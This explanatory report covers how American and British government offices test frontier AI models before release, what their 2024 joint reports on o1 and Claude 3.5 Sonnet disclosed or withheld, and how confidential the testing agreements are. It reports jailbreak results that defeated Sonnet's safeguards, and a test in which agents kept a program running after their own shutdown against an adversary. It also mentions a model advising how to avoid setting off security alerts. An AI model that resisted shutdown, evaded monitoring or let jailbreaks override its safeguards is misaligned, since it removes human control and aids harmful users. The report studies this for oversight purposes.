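# What governments publish, and withhold, from tests of AI models before release

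## How governments test AI models before release

In a pre-deployment test, an outside body examines an artificial intelligence model before the company that built it releases it to the public. The tests discussed here are of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Private firms and academics run such tests, as do two publicly funded government offices, one in the United States and one in the United Kingdom. In late 2024 the two offices jointly published long reports on two named models. Since then the American office has left most of its results unpublished, while the British office has published some and withheld others. Whether the missing results should reassure anyone depends first on what the offices do, whom they tell, and what they could do about a bad result.

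### The two testing bodies

Both offices date from November 2023. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025; UK AISI is short for both names. The institute developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That may have changed, since the House of Commons committee that reported on AI safety in November 2026 oversees a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

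The American office began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), under an executive order from President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission stressed American competitiveness and threats from foreign systems, Investing News Network reported in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Tom's Hardware judged in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026) that the testing had changed less than the rhetoric.

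In late September 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. That is probably why NIST's website now lists the office under a third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Nearly all of the testing record predates the change, so most of the documents use the names US AISI or CAISI.

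The American office has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British office's, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026. It has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post in April 2026 after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the office to report to it informally. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the office.

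NIST describes the office as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, and also gives it the job of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The office can still run honest tests, but it has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it examines. That affects how much readers can infer from its silence.

### One test from start to finish

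Before a test, a developer voluntarily signs an agreement that gives a government body access to a model and may also set what either side can publish. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the first American agreements in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk noted in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. In Britain, some testing arrangements are part of wider memoranda between the government and a company. AISI lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere among the firms whose memoranda include a commitment to work with the institute.

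Before the planned release, the developer gives government staff access to the new model. They ask it questions, set it tasks and score the results, often over many repeated runs. The developer's schedule limits how long they can test. If they fail to get something dangerous out of the model in that time, a determined person with several months may still succeed. A short test is therefore much better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one.

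Testing has become harder as developers have moved from chatbots to agents, models that carry out long chains of actions on a computer without a person approving each step. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent booking a flight. Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so it could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. To catch the mistake, a tester has to review every step the agent took.

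After testing, the staff give their findings to the developer, who may repair a weakness, add a filter or change nothing. Any changes are voluntary, and CAISI's announcement of the May 2026 agreements refers to "driving voluntary product improvements". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that UK AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment tests. The figure comes from the annual report of the institute's parent department, so the government is reporting on its own work.

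The developer then decides whether and when to release the model. Afterwards, the testers may publish a report, as the two offices did on 18 December 2024 for OpenAI's model o1. The developer may describe the test in its system card, the report on a model's abilities, risks and tests that companies usually issue at release. The testers and the developer may also publish nothing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. The count may also include tests of models already on sale, which the agreements allow. The announcement did not name any of the models.

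### What the testers look for

AISI says its tests cover cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities, and the effectiveness of safeguards. The American list is similar, although NIST limits the office to "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

In biology and chemistry, testers assess whether a model would give someone real help in making a pathogen or toxic agent, beyond what that person could find in a library. This requires specialists who can tell usable laboratory instructions from plausible but wrong ones. In cyber tests, testers check whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. A high score is hard to interpret because the same skill could help both attackers and people who defend computer systems.

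Tests of software and AI development measure how much engineering work a model can do alone, including building other AI models. A model that does this work well could speed up the development of its own successors and act for long stretches with little human supervision. These possibilities are more of a concern here than any single misuse.

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Staff test them by trying to get past them, for example with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick the model into answering.

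Safeguards also interfere with all the other tests. If a tester asks a model how to culture a dangerous bacterium and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard held against that wording on that day, but not whether the model could have answered correctly. For this reason, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to CAISI. Testers can then measure what the model is able to do, and test the safeguards separately on the version meant for customers.

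Readers of a published result need to know whether the staff tested the model with its safeguards in place. Ordinary customers may not be able to get the help that a model gave testers with its safeguards removed. A reassuring score from a fully protected model, meanwhile, may reveal little about what happens once someone breaks the protection. Safeguards are even less effective on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, NIST (2026) observed that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

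### What the bodies can do about a bad result

Neither office could block a release when the testing began. As of November 2026 neither appears to have gained that power.

In the United States, NIST describes an office that makes voluntary agreements and helps industry write voluntary standards. The duties NIST lists for the office include no power to delay a product. In May 2026, the office still lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware. Some lawmakers had drafted bills to provide it, but Congress had passed none.

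The British position is similar. UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and depends on the companies' goodwill. Its access to new models came into question in the autumn of 2026. In September, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was over. In a letter that month, UK AISI disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

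Accounts differ on how much access Britain had lost in between. Infosecurity Magazine, in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, says without qualification that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States. The Indian Express, in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, more cautiously reports that ministers never confirmed any loss of access beyond the one model. If the September reports are right, they also suggest that the American government has more influence over who sees a model than its statutes indicate, since it apparently got what it wanted by asking.

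Also in October, the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that the plans in Narayan's speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Her view is compatible with Smith's because she was judging the speech, and the clause has no legal force until Parliament passes it. On 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed a "lack of statutory powers for model access" and the lack of a power to stop a dangerous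 system among the gaps in British law.

### Who learns the result

A test result has four possible audiences, and it can reach any one of them without reaching the others.

The developer learns the results first and usually learns the most. Other government agencies come next. In the United States, they have a standing channel called the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government. CAISI convenes the taskforce and receives regular feedback through it, and evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests. The American agreements also support testing in classified settings, and those results will tend to stay with officials who hold a security clearance.

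No comparable channel for legislators appears in the public record. When reports on certain AI systems stopped appearing, members of Congress had to ask why, and they began asking in August 2026, according to the Associated Press. The public depends on what the testers or the developer choose to publish, on leaks, and on freedom of information laws, which let anyone request government records, subject to exemptions. In car safety, by contrast, the American road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, so buyers and senators can read the same results as the manufacturer.

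Nondisclosure and selective publication are two kinds of withholding that are easy to confuse. Nondisclosure means publishing nothing about a test, sometimes not even that it took place. Selective publication means releasing some results and withholding others, whether by model, subject or finding. It can mislead even when every published sentence is true, because a reader who sees three results cannot tell how many others exist or why the testers chose these three.

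The US government publishes some of its test results and withholds others. Most of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations are under nondisclosure. Yet NIST released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, even after a June 2026 order to stop public reports. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, came out the same month. By mid-November NIST was also listing new guidance from the renamed office on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it wrote that the office "has stopped publishing its research", although guidance on good practice does not replace test results.

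A government can keep test results secret and still publish the rules of testing. Under a June 2026 executive order on AI security, American agencies judge which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework sets out how developers may submit those models for review before release. The White House had finished the framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but in September it had still not released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Without the rules, an outsider who hears nothing about a new model cannot tell whether it passed a review, failed one, or never went through one.

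## The two joint American and British reports of late 2024

The two joint reports cover OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are long out of date, but the reports, which total roughly 80 pages, are still the fullest disclosure of this kind. The institutes set out their methods, scores and margins of error, and openly described much of what went wrong. They also left things out, usually without giving a reason.

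US AISI and UK AISI published both reports after the models were on sale. Anthropic released the new Sonnet on 22 October, and the report on it came out on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report on it (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) came out on 18 December. The developers had the initial findings before release, but customers used the models for two to four weeks without knowing what the testers had found.

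There is a decent case for some delay, because a report published before launch would reveal an unreleased product and might expose a weakness before the developer could fix it. Those reasons no longer apply once the product launches, and the institutes did not explain why they waited longer. Perhaps staff needed the time to write up their results. In the meantime, buyers of o1 had the system card, in which OpenAI (2024) said in one sentence that both institutes had tested a version of the model and that their evaluations were "not included in this report".

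### How the institutes ran the tests

The two institutes issued joint reports, but each ran its own tests and compared notes with the other on methods and on what the results meant. The trade news service MLex put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

The institutes compared each new model with models already on sale. They compared the new Sonnet with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and they compared o1 with those three and the new Sonnet. The reasoning is that a model probably adds little danger if it can do no more than products people have been able to buy for months. This reasoning works less well over a long series of releases, because small increases in capability can add up to a large one.

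In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task and a list of tools, ran the command the model sent back on an isolated virtual computer, returned the output, and repeated this until the model finished or ran out of steps. For most of the cyber results, staff counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This is a sensible measure because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and try again, but it produces higher figures than a single attempt would.

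A model's score also depends on how well the testers' software suits it. In the first round, staff had tuned the software mainly for the two Sonnet models, which gave the new Sonnet a good chance to show any dangerous ability but may have put its rivals at a disadvantage. The early version of o1 often made errors when calling tools or formatting its output. Staff built in ways to recover from these errors, but US AISI and UK AISI warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher.

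The table gives the main published scores, with the best comparison model's score in brackets. The two models were tested in different rounds with different set-ups, so their scores are a poor guide to which model was better.

| Test | Institute | New Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved within ten attempts | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber challenges, "technical non-expert" level | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
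| Cyber challenges, "apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| Machine learning | UK | 5% (0%) | 2% (2%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

### Biology

All the published biology results come from US AISI. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, and chose five of its eight categories, covering DNA and protein sequences, cloning (copying pieces of DNA), laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. The benchmark's creators had also tested biologists with PhD-level expertise, so US AISI had a human score for comparison.

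The new Sonnet did significantly worse than the biologists on cloning, protocols and figures, and about as well on tables. It slightly beat them on sequences, but only after US AISI had given it a programming environment with standard bioinformatics software. o1 also matched the biologists on tables and did worse in the other four categories. But when staff asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most common answer, it matched the biologists on cloning as well. Both results show how easily a test can understate a model's abilities, since real users have access to similar software and can ask a question more than once.

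Multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability, since it may reach the right answer by eliminating the wrong ones. When US AISI tested o1, it rewrote five types of sequence question so that the model had to supply the answer itself, and scores generally fell. The drop is not conclusive, because many of the answers marked wrong were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

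These questions test skills that a vaccine researcher needs as much as a bioterrorist does. In the Sonnet report the institutes acknowledged that they had not covered "unequivocally risky activities, such as biological weapons knowledge". Readers got, at best, indirect evidence of whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

### Cyber

UK AISI set 47 challenges, 15 of them public and 32 written privately by its own and outside experts. In each, the model had to find a hidden string of text in a target system, usually by discovering and exploiting a weakness. Reviewers rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" is someone like a software engineer who knows little about security, while an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience.

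The new Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert challenges and 36% of the 14 apprentice ones, slightly more than the June version on both. Staff also gave it hints on some tasks it had failed, to see how much human help it needed. On the hardest of these, it consistently found two of the three weaknesses, but UK AISI saw no sign that it could complete the core of the attack even with more hints. This exercise is useful because a real attacker would probably work alongside the model. The o1 report has no comparable exercise.

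o1 solved 79% of the non-expert challenges against 90% for the new Sonnet. At apprentice level the report contradicts itself. Its summary of the cyber results gives o1 46%, equal to the best comparison model, but the detailed results give it 36%. There were 13 challenges at this level. Solving six of them comes to 46%, and no whole number comes to 36%, so the higher figure is probably right. The lower one is also o1's score on apprentice-level vulnerability discovery alone, and someone may have copied it from there. NIST's web summary for general readers, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, uses 36%. Anyone who read only the summary therefore got the more reassuring number, and probably the wrong one.

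The American tests used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from professional hacking competitions. The new Sonnet solved 32.5% within ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference too small to be meaningful. o1 solved 45% against 35%, or 18 challenges against 14. It solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model did. It solved one of those three on all ten attempts, another on three attempts and the third on one.

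This is the clearest sign of a new ability in either report, and it comes from a handful of tasks. Each score has a standard error of about eight percentage points. The gap is somewhat more convincing than those errors alone would make it, because all the models faced the same challenges and o1 missed none that the others solved. Still, the gap could easily have been smaller on a different set of 40 challenges.

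Both sets of tests had limits at the difficult end. No model solved any of the 16 Cybench challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. UK AISI's scale of difficulty runs up to the skills of a well-resourced nation state, but the institute had only two expert-level challenges and none harder. It could say fairly confidently that these models were useful to beginners, but it had little means of finding out how much they would help a skilled team. In the o1 report, it said it lacked the time to estimate the most the model could do.

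### Software and AI development

US AISI gave the models nine machine-learning tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark. In one, the agent had to train a program to identify marine wildlife in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting point, and 100% meant matching the best human entry. The new Sonnet averaged 57%. The best comparison model averaged 48% according to the report's summary and 46% according to its detailed table, and the new Sonnet's lead was not statistically significant by either figure.

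A month later, in the December round, o1 averaged 48% and the same Sonnet model scored 49%, so comparing the headline figures from the two reports would overstate Sonnet's lead. US AISI had changed the limits on agents between the rounds. In the first, an agent had up to 60 messages and could run each tool for ten minutes at a time. In the second, it had 100 messages but only two hours of tool time in total. The December table also lists eight tasks, although the text gives the number as nine, and the published averages match the eight. The missing task involved predicting house prices, and the institutes did not explain its absence.

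UK AISI used its own collection of tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On software engineering, o1 succeeded in 50% of attempts, against 67% for the new Sonnet. A good part of that gap comes from one family of tasks, in which the agent has to notice that a tool it relies on may be faulty. On these tasks o1 scored 24% and Sonnet 72%. The institutes listed this family under general reasoning, but the published averages are only correct if it counts as software engineering. Without it, the software engineering scores would be about 54% for o1 and 66% for Sonnet.

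In another December task, the agent had to keep a program writing a particular value to a file after the agent itself had been shut down, while an adversary tried to stop it. This is a simple stand-in for a model that acts to outlast human control. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts and Sonnet in 21%. These figures appear in a results table, but not in the report's own summary or NIST's web summary.

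Sonnet succeeded in 22% of attempts at work that would take a human expert an hour or more, and o1 in 12%. By these measures, neither model was close to doing an AI engineer's job unaided in late 2024.

### Safeguards

Only the Sonnet report covers safeguards. Both institutes used jailbreaks to try to make the model answer requests it would normally refuse, on subjects such as fraud, hacking, and chemical and biological weapons. Most of the jailbreaks were already public or based on public methods. The institutes referred to the jailbreaks by number, which kept the report from serving as instructions.

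One attack that UK AISI wrote for the June version of Sonnet worked unchanged on the new version. On a public set of harmful requests, the model complied about 78% of the time on a single attempt and 98% of the time within five. It also stayed capable under the attack, scoring almost the same as before on a set of difficult science questions. When the model worked as an agent, a simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%.

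US AISI used an AI model to grade the answers from 1 (no help at all) to 5 (exceptional). Without a jailbreak, 98% of responses scored 1, but under each of the four jailbreaks tested, at least half scored 4 or 5. On 50 sample answers, the grading model gave the same mark as staff 32 times, and most of its other marks were one point off. The grading was rough, but the difference between responses with and without a jailbreak is far too large for grading errors to explain.

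UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting harmful answers. This is the most clearly negative finding in either report, and the institutes published it about a named company that had voluntarily given them access. They softened it by adding that other public AI systems had similar weaknesses, but it is still good evidence that a voluntary arrangement could produce an unflattering public result.

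The safeguards tests also partly show how much access the testers had. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that UK AISI had also examined the June Sonnet before its release. The post's author suspected that this access was very shallow, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. By October, US AISI at least had better access. Its automated grader ran on a "helpful-only" version of the new Sonnet, which was built not to refuse requests and which Anthropic does not offer to the public.

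### What the institutes left out

The most conspicuous omission is the British work on biology. Both reports state that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The word "findings" implies that UK AISI had test results to withhold. MLex noticed the omission on the day the Sonnet report came out. The institutes gave no reason for it in the reports or the web summaries.

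UK AISI may have withheld its biology results because a detailed account of where a model helps with dangerous biology, and where it fails, could help people who want to cause harm. That would be a good reason to keep back the questions and detailed scores, but a weaker reason to keep back a one-line conclusion, such as whether the new model did better than the old one. The same reason would apply whether the results were worrying or dull, so readers can learn very little about them from UK AISI's decision to withhold them.

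The o1 report has no section on safeguards. The institutes had described four subjects in November, but in December they described three without mentioning the change. They said the version of o1 they tested did not have all the protections planned for the public release, but they did not give this as the reason for leaving safeguards out. It would have been a sensible reason, because a test of unfinished protections would tell customers little. Their statement that they assessed three subjects suggests that they did not test the safeguards, rather than that they tested them and withheld the results.

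By Christmas 2024 the institutes had published a finding that Anthropic's safeguards were easy to get past, but nothing on o1's safeguards. OpenAI had described the o1 family as its "most robust models to date". Nobody had published the same test for both companies, so the evidence did not show that o1 was harder to misuse, though a customer comparing the two could easily have concluded that it was.

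There are also smaller omissions. Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed the records of the American cyber tests and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and how the models' strengths would carry over to real attacks. Those opinions may well have been more informative than the scores, but the report includes none of them. UK AISI also briefly mentioned "additional testing" of o1-preview, in which the model could warn a user when a technique might set off security alerts and advise on how to avoid that. UK AISI thought o1 could probably do the same, but published no method or score.

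The institutes were willing to explain an omission when the reason was practical. US AISI skipped one repeat of the sequence questions because asking 600 of them 20 times each would have cost too much. UK AISI said that lack of time had limited its cyber tests. So the missing explanation for biology looks more like a decision than an oversight, though the reports give no indication of who made that decision.

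### The disclaimer and how people read the reports

Both reports open with the same warning that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes explained that they had measured a few abilities at one point in time, with methods that were still changing, and that judging the risk would require information they had not gathered.

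The disclaimer is methodologically sound. A test can show that a model solves apprentice-level hacking challenges, but whether that makes it dangerous to release depends on who will use it, what other tools those people could use, and how well their targets defend themselves. The disclaimer also spared the two offices, which had no power to stop a release, from having to say whether they would have wanted to stop one.

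If 47 pages of published test results do not amount to a judgement that a model is safe, neither does the mere fact that a government tested it.

NIST left the warning out of the web summaries, so many readers will never have seen it. Both summaries call the findings preliminary, and the one for Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, adds that the safeguard results alone cannot determine the model's risks. But the o1 summary begins its findings by saying that the model "largely demonstrated performance on par" with the comparison models, apart from cryptography. A casual reader could reasonably take that as an all-clear.

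In a part of the o1 system card about safety, OpenAI presented the tests as part of its "continued effort to partner with external experts". It did not claim that the institutes had approved the model. This description is accurate, but it let the company take some credit for the tests before anyone outside could see the results.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, read the results as a warning, finding "significant shortcomings that raise alarming questions about the state of AI safety" in Sonnet's biology and safeguard results (Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*). The institutes' figures support this view on safeguards. The Center went further than the institutes did on biology, where the new Sonnet had beaten the human experts in only one of the five categories. The British results might have shown whether there was more to worry about.

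### What an outsider could check

Once the models were on sale, an outsider with some skill and a modest budget could repeat a fair part of the American work. Cybench, LAB-Bench and MLAgentBench are all public, and the institutes described their set-ups in enough detail for someone to attempt something similar. The results would be unlikely to match exactly, because US AISI had fixed bugs and rewritten instructions in the benchmarks, and both institutes tested pre-release versions that may have differed from the ones customers got. Even the institutes' own scores varied slightly. The new Sonnet solved 32.5% of Cybench in the first report and 35% in the second, a difference of one challenge.

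The British results are harder to verify. Two-thirds of the cyber challenges are private, as is one of the sets of harmful requests, which UK AISI wrote with advice from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Outsiders have to take the scores on these tests on trust, but keeping the questions private prevents developers from training their models on the answers. UK AISI compared Sonnet's scores on the public and private cyber challenges to check whether the model had seen the public ones before. It scored slightly lower on the private ones, but the sample was too small to settle the question.

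A careful reader can find the missing machine-learning task and the impossible 36% by adding up the tables, without running any tests. Neither error changes the overall picture, but they show why publication is useful, since nobody outside government could have caught a similar error in an unpublished report.

The institutes wrote of a "limited period" of access but did not say in either report how many days it lasted. They did not describe what, if anything, the developers changed after seeing the initial findings. They also did not say whether Anthropic or OpenAI read the reports before publication or could ask for cuts. That would depend on the agreements the companies had signed.

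## What the testing agreements say about confidentiality

Neither government appears to have published the full text of any agreement under which it tests a developer's models, and nobody seems to have leaked one or obtained one under freedom of information law. The public has a few press releases, three short British memoranda, a policy statement and a minister's answer in Parliament. These give a fair idea of the access the companies promised, but almost no idea of who controls the results.

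### The American agreements

NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, describes the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding. They covered major new models before and after release. US AISI and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks, and US AISI planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The announcement does not mention confidentiality or publication.

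Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. She may have relied on what the term usually means rather than on the documents themselves. Even in a non-binding memorandum, the parties can agree to one binding clause about confidentiality. Without such a clause, a company that disliked a report could still stop providing models.

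The best evidence about the 2024 terms is that the institutes published both joint reports within four months of the agreements, including the finding against Anthropic's safeguards. The memoranda therefore cannot have banned publication outright. They may have let US AISI decide whether to publish, or they may have required the company's consent each time, in which case Anthropic consented to an unflattering report.

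In its May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, NIST said both earlier agreements had been renegotiated in response to directives from the commerce secretary and to the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy programme of July 2025. It did not describe the changes. The announcement also covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST said CAISI had drafted to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news analysis from the same month, noted that the administration had not disclosed the details of the agreements or any controls it might place on a model after a bad result.

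The new terms may have made publication harder, but they may not be the reason American reports on these companies' models largely stopped. That happened well before the announcement, and NIST did not say when the renegotiation took place.

Officials cannot publish a classified finding even if the developer agrees, and the developer's own staff may need security clearance to read their model's full results. NIST has not said how many tests take place in classified settings, or whether staff write unclassified summaries afterwards.

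### The British memoranda

The British government has published more documents. In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published memoranda with three leading developers, but they deal largely with public services, scientific research and investment. Only a small part of each concerns the AI Security Institute.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025) provides for the company and the institute to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is worded more loosely, with cooperation that "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025) contains the strongest commitment,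 that the company will give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum lasts 36 months.

None of the three agreements contains a term on who may publish test results or who must keep them confidential. The Google DeepMind memorandum has a paragraph on data, but it concerns privacy law and personal information. All three agreements are voluntary and not legally binding, and they leave any binding agreements unaffected. The wording about binding agreements is standard, so it does not prove that any exist.

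The dates are better evidence. The institute tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for the joint reports of late 2024, before either company had signed its British memorandum. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, a company post by Isaac and Larter (2025), says that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute on testing since November 2023. That was two years before its memorandum. This testing must have rested on some earlier arrangement, which the government has not published. The arrangement could be a set of contracts or an exchange of emails, though contracts seem more likely, since a company that hands over an unreleased model would normally want enforceable promises.

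In August 2026, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) also listed Microsoft among the companies that had reached agreements with the institute. The text of Microsoft's agreement does not appear to be public either.

Isaac and Larter listed "joint reports and publications" among the plans for the new partnership. The research they described covers monitoring how models reason, the social and emotional effects of AI, and its economic effects. A commitment to publish such research does not oblige the partners to publish the results of tests on the next Gemini model.

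### What the British government has said about publication

The AI Safety Institute (2024) said in an early statement of its approach to testing that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would also keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. More recently, AISI has said that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. "Cannot" could mean that a contract or the law prevents release, or that the institute itself has decided against it.

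In January 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, answered a written question in Parliament about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the kind of early access Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. He replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers). He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

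Yet nine months later he named Gemini 4 Argon as a model under test. Evidently, either the agreements do not stop ministers from naming a model, or Google agreed to the announcement. The refusal in January therefore looks more like a choice than a legal obligation, at least for Google's models.

Anyone can request a testing agreement under the Freedom of Information Act, but no such request appears to be public, so it is unclear which exemptions officials would cite if they refused. People have used the Act to ask about the published memoranda. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that a consultancy called Valliance learned this way that DSIT had run no trials under the OpenAI memorandum. Requesters now also have to work out which department to ask, because by June 2026 the AI Security Institute's page on the government website listed it as part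 of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, rather than DSIT.

### What a reader would want to know

The table sets out the main questions that a reader would put to a testing agreement, and how far the public record answers them.

| Question | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agreement legally binding? | Partly known: Jackson described the 2024 memoranda as non-binding, but the status of the 2026 agreements is unclear | Known for the three memoranda, which are not binding; unknown for any separate contract |
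| Who may publish results? | Partly known: US AISI and the developers have both done so | Partly known: the institute and the developers have both done so |
| Who reviews a draft before publication? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can the developer veto a report or demand cuts? | Unknown | Unknown |
| How long does confidentiality last? | Unknown | Unknown |
| May anyone acknowledge that a test took place? | Partly known: developers have done so, while CAISI has given a total without naming models | Partly known: developers have done so, while ministers name some models and decline to discuss others |

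The "partly known" entries are based on what the parties have done, which is weaker evidence than a written term. In September 2025, for example, NIST referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic about the security improvements that followed CAISI's tests. The developers were free to publish those accounts, but they may have a general right to publish or may have asked permission for those two posts.

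The most important question is whether a developer can veto publication. Readers lose very little if it can only check a draft for trade secrets, but if it can stop publication, only the reports it tolerates will appear, and the worst results may be among those withheld. The two joint reports do not settle the question, since Anthropic may have had a veto and chosen not to use it, perhaps because the institutes compared its safeguards with those of other systems that had similar weaknesses.

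### Secrecy without a confidentiality clause

Even if the agreements did not promise confidentiality, the general law would let officials keep a good deal private. There appears to be no public case of either government applying these rules to an AI test, so what follows describes what the rules allow.

The US Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency has obtained from someone outside the federal government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when a company normally keeps it private and supplied it under an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality clause in a testing agreement could provide that assurance. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without authority.

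A developer's notes on how its filters work would almost certainly qualify under these rules. A score that government staff measured themselves is harder to describe as information obtained from the company, though the government could withhold it if it would reveal what the company had told them. Other exemptions cover classified information and some internal discussions.

The rules on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) could fill much of this gap. In a CRADA, a federal laboratory does research with an outside partner, and the government may keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years, even if its own staff produced them. CAISI has signed at least one CRADA, with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation between organisations (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). But NIST called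 the 2024 documents with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding, and the 2026 documents simply "agreements", so it is unknown whether the five-year rule covers any developer's test results.

British law has similar exemptions for information given to the government in confidence, for commercial interests and for national security. Officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure when applying the last two. The confidentiality exemption, like its American counterpart, covers information that an authority obtained from someone else, so it would protect a developer's technical documents more readily than the institute's own scores.

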